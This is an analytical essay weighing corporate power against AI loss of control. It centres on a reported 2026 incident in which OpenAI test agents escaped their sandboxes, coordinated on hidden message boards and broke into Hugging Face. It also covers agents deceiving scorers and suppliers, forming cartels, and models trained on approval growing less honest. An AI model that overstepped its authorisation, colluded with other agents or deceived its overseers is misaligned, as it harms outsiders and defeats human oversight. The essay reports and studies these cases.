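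The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the objection from the left in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin. He agrees with much of what critics say about companies. An obedient AI that could do any job would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages, breaks or union. But he isn't reassured when friends on the left tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, and he doesn't accept that people could just unplug an AI that went wrong. He suggests that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier, because by the time an AI could threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence.

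Controlling an AI therefore requires someone both able and willing to switch it off. SE Gyges dismisses rogue AI partly because people can unplug it, but doesn't address whether they would. If Lovely is right, a company's power could be the reason a dangerous machine keeps running. Lovely complains that socialists who refuse to think about future AI are giving up their say in how it develops.

### A worked comparison

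Which danger is larger depends on three probabilities. Let *p* be the probability that the company keeps control of its AI, *a* the probability that owners who have control do grave harm with it, and *b* the probability that an AI does grave harm if control fails. Corporate power is the larger danger only if

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

The numbers in this table are invented, and they only illustrate how the comparison works.

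| | *p* | *a* | *b* | Danger from owners | Danger from lost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident about control | 90% | 20% | 80% | 18% | 8% |
| Doubtful about control | 60% | 20% | 80% | 12% | 32% |

The two rows differ only in *p*, and that difference reverses the ranking. With these values of *a* and *b*, the two dangers are equal when *p* is 80%. So two people can agree about how badly companies behave and still disagree about the main danger, because one is more confident that engineers can control the AI.

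The total danger falls from 44% in the doubtful row to 26% in the confident one, but the danger from owners rises from 12% to 18%. If these numbers were right, better control of AI would make the world safer overall but make companies more dangerous.

The formula treats both harms as equally bad. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times worse than permanent rule by a company would multiply the last column by ten, making loss of control the larger danger in both rows. The formula also treats control as all or nothing, but a real AI might obey for years and then fail at a bad moment.

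### Control as ordinary engineering

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor give the most developed reply to the objection. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but deny that this must give it power over the world. They would rather stop AI from becoming very powerful than try to ensure that a very powerful AI has the right goals, which is the aim of many alignment researchers.

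Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI under control largely with methods that engineers already use. An AI would have access only to what its task required, and people could undo its actions. Monitors would watch for unusual behaviour, and automatic cut-offs would stop the system at set limits, much as circuit breakers halt trading in a stock market crash. People wouldn't have to approve every decision, because Narayanan and Kapoor think this would either waste the benefits of automation or lead people to approve decisions without really checking them.

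Narayanan and Kapoor also think that organisations would notice a machine that followed instructions too literally to be safe long before it had much responsibility. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive AI might behave well in early tasks like this and misbehave later. They call this an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI to detect deception.

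This reply raises *p*, but it also lowers *b*, because stronger cyber defences and protected infrastructure would limit the damage from an AI that escaped. If such defences cut *b* from 80% to 20% in the doubtful row, the danger from lost control would fall from 32% to 8%, putting it below the 12% from owners.

Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't put real numbers into the formula. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the matter. The lack of a basis for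 estimating *p* is a good reason not to treat anyone's value for it as a finding, including the values of people who are confident about control.

A post on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the claim that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. It also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too quickly that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects will arrive gradually. The post has a point, since electricity took decades to transform factories but could not try to get around its safety devices, as an AI might. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that existential threats are valid concerns, but that bottlenecks will spread AI's effects over decades. Slow adoption would give people time to fix products, but it offers less protection against an AI that escapes from its developer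 before anybody has adopted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of this criticism. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, but are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest enough in it. Their engineering case may still be right, but it has always depended on companies doing the necessary work.

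Narayanan and Kapoor had already described one case in which corporate power would make a failure of control worse. Ordinarily, a careless company goes out of business. But if one company's AI agent controlled almost every consumer device, its mistakes could destroy data all over the world before market pressure had any effect. They think this concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the possibility of accidents, and they want to prevent it by decentralising AI.

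### The year before superintelligence

Daron Acemoglu, co-author of *Power and Progress*, argues that companies will be dangerous before machines are. His column in the Oman Observer, *The AI safety debate is all wrong* (2024), supposes that superintelligence will arrive at some time T, perhaps 2040, and that AI won't act autonomously until then. A year before T, AI would be nearly superintelligent, and people would still control it. Acemoglu calls them Corporation X.

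Corporation X could use its AI to destroy democracy. It could also do so by accident, for example by enriching its shareholders until inequality became too great for democracy to work properly. Safeguards in its models wouldn't matter, because the company could use the technology however it wanted. Acemoglu doesn't think a rival, Corporation Y, would keep Corporation X in check, since competition could make both more ruthless. He concludes that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence wouldn't make people safe, and that democracies need much stronger institutions to restrain technology companies.

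In the year before T, *p* is 100% by definition, so all the danger comes from the owners. Acemoglu recognises that AI might start to act by itself before it becomes superintelligent, and says that T would then be that earlier date. This keeps people in charge until T, but their AI may not be close to superintelligence by then. AI agents already carry out long tasks by themselves. If that counts as acting autonomously, T has passed, and no company had an AI that could enslave a country in the year before it.

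Even if Acemoglu is right about which danger comes first, that danger isn't necessarily the larger one. If Corporation X behaved tolerably for a year, T would still arrive. His argument does give governments a good reason to begin with companies, because a society that couldn't restrain a company with obedient AI would probably do no better once the AI stopped obeying.

### The maker's responsibility

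Another reply is that a company is responsible for its product even if it can't control it. A brewery can't excuse an exploding boiler by saying the boiler acted on its own. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor gave developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Their 2026 AI as Normal Technology essay adds that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. Liability would stop companies from blaming their machines and give them a financial reason to improve control.

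This reply makes the exclusive version harder to defend, because holding a company responsible for losing control of its AI means accepting that control can be lost. Such a company is also dangerous because it built something it couldn't handle, which is not the reason critics usually give. Critics can fairly answer that imposing a risk on millions of people without asking them is also a kind of power. But liability works only if the company can pay and the courts still function, and nobody would be left to sue after the sort of catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

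### Does misuse replace the risk from autonomous AI?

Acemoglu treats misuse by people as a reason to worry less about AI acting by itself, while others regard it as an additional problem. Koçak and colleagues found this disagreement when they used several language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. The podcast's guests include many AI researchers and executives.

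They classified 209 conclusions about existential risk as optimistic (87), pessimistic (106) or neutral (16), and compared the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones. About two-thirds of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect or what will happen, and only 11% were about values. For example, Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and countermeasures to keep up with it. Optimists and pessimists like these disagree much more about *p* and *b* than about how bad a catastrophe would be.

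On misuse, eight guests argued that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who use it. Four others said the real risk was AI amplifying harms such as fraud and inequality. Koçak and colleagues class both groups as optimists about existential risk. Among the pessimists, the most common argument about misuse, made by seven guests, was that a few companies or states, or a single AI system, could use concentrated AI power to oppress whole populations, perhaps permanently.

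These counts show that some people who don't dismiss existential risk also fear concentrated power. The counts depend on whom the podcast invited, so they can't show who is right. The eight guests' conclusion depends on their claim that AI has no will of its own, or at least that it will keep doing what people tell it. People's misuse of AI is not evidence for that claim, since a dictator may misuse an army for years and then lose control of it.

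The two dangers could also make each other worse. A company that had escaped outside supervision could hand more and more decisions to its AI, and nobody would be in a position to object. If the AI then failed, the company would already have weakened the regulators and rivals who might have contained it.

### The evidence of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that AI simply does as it is told. But OpenAI noticed the problem and kept the model from the public, so the company still had control in the sense that matters most.

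The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found something similar in an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed a cyberattack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%. The institute tested Astra before release and without some of OpenAI's usual safeguards, so customers wouldn't necessarily see this behaviour.

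The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol counts against the exclusive version, but it doesn't prove that Astra was less obedient. The older model may have been just as likely to attempt an attack but less able to complete it.

AI developers rate the risks of their own models while having products to sell, and their ratings mostly measure what a model could do rather than whether it would obey. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A more capable model could do more harm either in its owner's hands or if it escaped, so these ratings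 raise both *a* and *b* without showing which danger is larger.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that commercially released models with reasonable safeguards have shown no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, and that human misuse is a far more obvious risk. It says that every high-profile incident involved models in settings that tested their limits, and compares these tests to test flights that push a prototype aircraft to extremes to find its faults. The comparison fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, where testing worked as intended. It is less convincing when a test harms outsiders, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. By OpenAI's own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

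So far, the harm from such failures has been limited. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, warns that the damage could be far greater if agents chose a more important target with weaker security. Companies might also respond too slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants had to deal with a loss of control at an AI company. Monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

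This evidence cannot settle how a much stronger AI would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor take some comfort that agents misbehaved while they were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm, because this gave people a warning. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a stronger AI would hide its tracks better and so give no warning. Warnings also help only if companies act on them, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is still an open question whether public anger over these incidents will change how the companies behave.

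## Who was at fault when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Critics of AI companies blame the people who ran the tests. Many AI safety researchers are more alarmed that hundreds of agents did something nobody had asked them to do. Both groups rely mostly on two reports from 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers OpenAI had invited in.

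### From the first signs to the last shutdown

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent gets a piece of software with a particular weakness and has to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet. It ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its commercial products, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do.

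The trouble began in May, before these tests, when agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another through an internal service that supplied them with software, according to OpenAI's technical report. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission, but no shutdown followed.

On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised them there was no need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the software service, and responders then found signs that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.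 The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or its significance, although other responders had seen it eight days before the investigation began.

By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up a new board. The next day they broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company. On 10 July they found Hugging Face users' login credentials publicly visible online. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's own systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers, and copied some private data and code. KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions.

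Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. It announced the intrusion on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement, but did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity inside its own systems, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It then stopped the evaluation and told the public on 21 July. It reported shutting down the related models by 23 July, ended all training and use of the main one on 25 July, and found one more copy to shut down on 29 July.

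Sources differ on some of these dates. An article in Fortune (6 August 2026) dates the hack to 9 July, possibly because of the break-in at Modal. Another difference affects how much blame the staff deserve. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 3 November 2026) describes 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on the board that responders saw on 27 June. The outside researchers counted those agents and messages on the later board, which began on 8 July. The staff who let the evaluation continue in June made a bad decision, but they weren't looking at a conspiracy of that size.

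### The word "rogue"

Headlines soon said the models had "gone rogue", as in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" the day after OpenAI's announcement, in comments quoted by Common Dreams. She thinks people who use it mistake a faulty reward function for autonomy, and that the AI was working on a task people had given it.

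In a report for Princeton University, Nguyen and colleagues go further and call such events "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who start by asking why the model misbehaved may end up making OpenAI's defence for it.

The same Common Dreams report quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute, who draws almost the opposite lesson. He says that no one was using the AI to do harm and that "the AI itself was the attacker." He also wants governments to see what companies are building before release, so he isn't excusing OpenAI.

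This dispute is partly about what "rogue" means. The word can suggest a machine with a will of its own, which Khlaaf rightly says the incident doesn't demonstrate. It can also mean a machine that does what its operators have forbidden, and these agents did that. A faulty reward function doesn't rule out misalignment, because it is one of the main causes of misalignment. For example, thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter its users.

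Some people accept both readings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, blames both models that pursue a goal by any available means and competition that discourages companies from adding controls unilaterally. The Common Dreams commentary that ranks the "corporate collective" as the greater worry also takes the agents' collective seriously, describing the agents as copying human habits of cheating and covering their tracks. It adds that during the Cold War nobody seriously proposed letting competing companies run the nuclear arms race and regulate themselves.

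### Did anyone order the attack?

The best evidence on who was at fault is in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the records of about 1,300 agents, including the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later.

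The agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness and told that any other approach would fail. About 1,200 agents still joined the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many wrote that the attack was unethical or outside their task but took part anyway. According to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as permission. A few agents refused to take part.

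OpenAI's technical report presents the attack mainly as a search for answers to the test. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to do in the intended way. They had already worked out the flags by a shortcut and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained that way. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

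Khlaaf's explanation accounts for much of this, since training a system to score well can also reward it for finding ways around a test. It doesn't as easily explain why some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the others. OpenAI says it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and that the habit carried over to tests where the tool was switched off. If so, human decisions produced the cooperation, but nobody decided that the agents should cooperate in this test. Both sides could agree with that, but Nguyen and colleagues think the decisions explain the event, while Wildeford thinks the important fact is that ordinary-looking decisions led to an attack nobody intended.

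METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its counts of agents and messages. The records were too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Could OpenAI have seen it coming?

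Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the incident a "foreseeable governance failure". He points out that OpenAI chose to build a model with these abilities, chose the test's conditions and aims, and chose to leave safeguards off. He wrote this in July, before OpenAI's technical report provided better evidence for his argument.

By 5 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicate without permission, reach the internet and appear to take over an internal service. The company's records also show that agents used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users on 13 and 26 May, during training. OpenAI has found no link between the May activity and the attack, and the people running the July tests may not have known about the May activity. But anyone who had reviewed those records would have known that the agents would use strangers'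 Hugging Face accounts.

OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent. During training, some agents earned rewards by breaking into parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, and this became more common over one training run. The company then gave these agents a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

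According to press reports, OpenAI had received warnings that its way of training models could lead to an incident like this. Nguyen and colleagues find it telling that the company fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Neither fact proves that OpenAI ignored a specific prediction. The warnings were about training in general, and the researchers may have been fired for other reasons. A memo asking the company to stop these evaluations would be much stronger evidence, and if investigators find one, OpenAI will have great difficulty calling the attack unforeseeable.

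The best point in OpenAI's favour is that the agents used software flaws unknown even to the software's makers, so the company couldn't have predicted the exact route. But it didn't need to know the route to take precautions, any more than the owner of a dog that has escaped twice needs to know which part of the fence it will get through next. OpenAI almost concedes this. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its public summary the same day that they "should" have.

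### Could OpenAI have stopped it?

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no evidence to suggest that these agents could not be controlled". Much of what OpenAI has published supports this claim. The company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In tests after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by more than a factor of 100 when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. Once the company understood what was happening, it stopped the evaluation quickly.

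Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI did try to regain control on 5 and 6 July. It brought the rebuilt service online early on 6 July, but agents were back on the internet about two days later. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators of the service again. OpenAI's responders thought they had closed the gaps, but the agents found others.

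A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when there are tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been seven instead of 700, and one agent was enough to start the message board. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the outside researchers did not assess its safeguards.

"No evidence" is therefore too strong. Nguyen and colleagues could more defensibly say that nobody has shown these agents could have beaten the precautions OpenAI had but didn't use. That is still a serious charge against the company, but it covers only these agents, and the loss-of-control reading is largely about their successors. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot" and says it might be the last one people get.

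OpenAI could still stop its agents, but that was little use for about eight days after they entered Hugging Face, because it didn't know about the attack. Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), say that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had told the FBI. Better monitoring would fix this, as long as the agents can't fool the monitors. METR found that when the agents in July wrote about tampering with their own records, they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. But one agent also used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless.

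### Who should pay?

OpenAI would be the defendant on both readings, since nobody can sue an agent, but the readings differ over what a court would need to decide. Under ordinary American negligence law, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The word "rogue" could help OpenAI, because it suggests an event so new that no reasonable precaution would have prevented it. This is why Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to begin with what managers decided. The obvious events to examine would be the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July.

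Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks AI companies should be strictly liable for damage done by advanced AI, meaning that they would pay for it however careful they had been. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite, because some of the danger remains whatever precautions they take. Under Porcaro's proposal, a company that insisted its agents were impossible to control would be giving a reason to hold it liable. People who fear rogue machines and people who distrust companies could both support this rule.

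The main objection is that heavy penalties might encourage companies to keep quiet. Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, quotes Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, who thinks the worst outcome would be companies hiding failures for fear of automatic punishment. OpenAI did disclose its role within a day of discovering it, but it had little chance of hiding it, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. Laseter's worry applies more to failures that stay inside a company, such as the message board in May. Requiring companies to report those failures would address part of the problem, provided that the penalty for silence was heavier than the penalty for the failure.

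Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and incident reports. A kill switch would not have helped much between 11 and 19 July, because OpenAI did not know that it needed to use one. Incident reports might have helped if the law had covered what staff saw in May and June.

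As of 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. They also say at least a dozen more security incidents involving OpenAI have come to light. The officials running these inquiries can demand internal documents, which the outside researchers at METR and Redwood could not. OpenAI decided what those researchers would examine, and the agreed scope left out its safeguards, its response and how the behaviour arose in training. Jackson and Ford (2026) call these limits "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. As a result, there is independent evidence about what the agents did, but the public account of what managers knew and decided still comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

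## Does competition for profit make loss of control more likely?

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether commercial deadlines influenced its decision to restart its cyber tests on 7 July. If the causal version of the corporate-power argument is right, they did, or at least such decisions will keep happening while companies compete for profit. Competition could make developers skip precautions to finish ahead of a rival, and it could also change what they train their models to do.

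### A race in which caution costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument about skipped precautions into a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

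A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. The team's enmity towards its rivals, *e*, is 0 if it doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The more capable team has a lead, *d*, and chooses safety level *s*. The other team can do one of two things:

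- It can stand back. The leader wins, and the rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To overtake, it has to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then also its expected payoff.

Undercutting pays only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions up to *d*/*e* without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

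*s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it stands back or undercuts the leader on safety, so it gains nothing by cutting its precautions. If the leader alone tried to be more careful and chose 0.5, the rival could expect 0.25 by standing back and almost 0.3 by undercutting. It would undercut and win, raising the chance of disaster to just over 70%. A lead of 0.5, or an enmity of 0.2, would let the leader take every precaution.

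Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%. Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions. On this view, public rankings of AI models may do some harm, although Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another.

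These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody can measure a real company's lead or enmity on these scales. The model also leaves out much of what restrains companies. Customers may avoid an unreliable product, courts may award damages, and a small accident may frighten everyone into taking more care before a large one happens. Armstrong and colleagues mention other simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity and settling the race at once rather than over time. The model is too optimistic in one respect, because teams weigh the risk of losing their prize in a disaster but ignore the harm to bystanders.

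The model leaves out profit, which is its most important omission for the causal version. Its teams could be companies, armies or charities. Profit matters only if it raises enmity or rewards haste, as it would in a market where the winner takes nearly everything. It might matter most for a company deep in debt. If losing the race would bankrupt the company as surely as a disaster would, its owners have little to lose by taking risks, and its enmity is close to 1. But commercial ties can also lower enmity. Google has invested in Anthropic, so it would gain something if Anthropic won, whereas two governments that expect to go to war have no such stake in each other's success.

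The model therefore supports the claim that racing is dangerous, but it supports blaming profit only to the extent that profit drives the race. The survey by Saeri and colleagues showed that specialists take racing seriously.

The model also creates a problem for critics who want more competition. The shrinking gap between the best AI models is good for customers, but in this model a smaller lead means fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Mergers would usually reduce the danger, but they would also leave the most powerful AI in fewer hands, the outcome that critics of corporate power want to prevent.

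### When the sales target enters the training

A company with no rival close behind could still produce a misaligned AI by training it on the wrong target. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training AI to win customers, voters or followers makes it less honest. ("Moloch" is a nickname, from an essay by Scott Alexander, for competition that leaves everybody worse off.)

El and Zou used two small, freely available models, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama from Meta. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, an audience of 20 characters, all played by another AI model, compared two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the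 models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A different AI model checked messages about new items for false or harmful content.

The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Task and model | Gain in wins | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
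| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. These errors appeared even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. People also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

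The results are less uniform than the paper suggests when it concludes that competition "consistently erodes alignment". Llama became more popular on social media while spreading less disinformation. Its increase in sales misrepresentation may be partly noise, because three checks of the untrained model gave figures between 1.76% and 2.54%. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and education instead of by life story, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but disinformation in the election messages did not, and harmful encouragement in the social media posts fell slightly. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

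Even so, some of the increases are large, and the experiment shows how training for a commercial target could undermine an instruction. The models were told to be honest, but their training rewarded whatever the audience liked. That is a small failure of direct alignment, because a seller who wanted honest pitches would have got fewer of them. It is still far from loss of control, since none of the models resisted correction. The mechanism also doesn't require a company. A political party that trained a model on voters' approval, or a public broadcaster that trained one on audience figures, could expect much the same result.

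When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier to training a model to make sales or win attention on social media.

Users' approval affected a model's training in the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people soon find irritating, but it might not help someone who has come to depend on a chatbot and is very satisfied with it.

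In its longer explanation, OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had used its tests for problems such as deception more to track overall progress than to decide on launches, but promised that this kind of behaviour could block launches in future. Neither explanation mentions revenue. The evidence for a commercial motive comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who reported that the product team was interested in how often users returned.

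The update was a failure of alignment, but OpenAI never lost control of the model. It changed the chatbot's instructions late on a Sunday, began restoring the older version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later. The case supports the causal version's claim that commercial measures can make a model worse, but not its further claim that such a model would become hard to stop.

### Profit as the only score

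Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that each agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them dishonest. The agent starts with $500, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location and can send one another emails and money.

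Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, finished with just over $8,000 on average when it ran the business alone, and formed a price-fixing cartel when it had competitors, as Futurism reports. In a later contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the agents sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of what followed: the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. (Customers of a real cartel would be glad of this kind of treachery, though they would save only a cent.)

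Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a more worrying plan, in which Claude Fable 5 would make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The agents pursued the goal they had, so most of this conduct is a failure of social alignment. An owner who cared only about money might approve of it. But Fable 5's plan involved gaining power over somebody else in order to profit. Researchers who fear loss of control expect a misaligned AI to seek power whatever its goal, and an AI that learns to seek power in business might one day treat its owner's supervision as another obstacle. These simulations provide no evidence that any model has done this.

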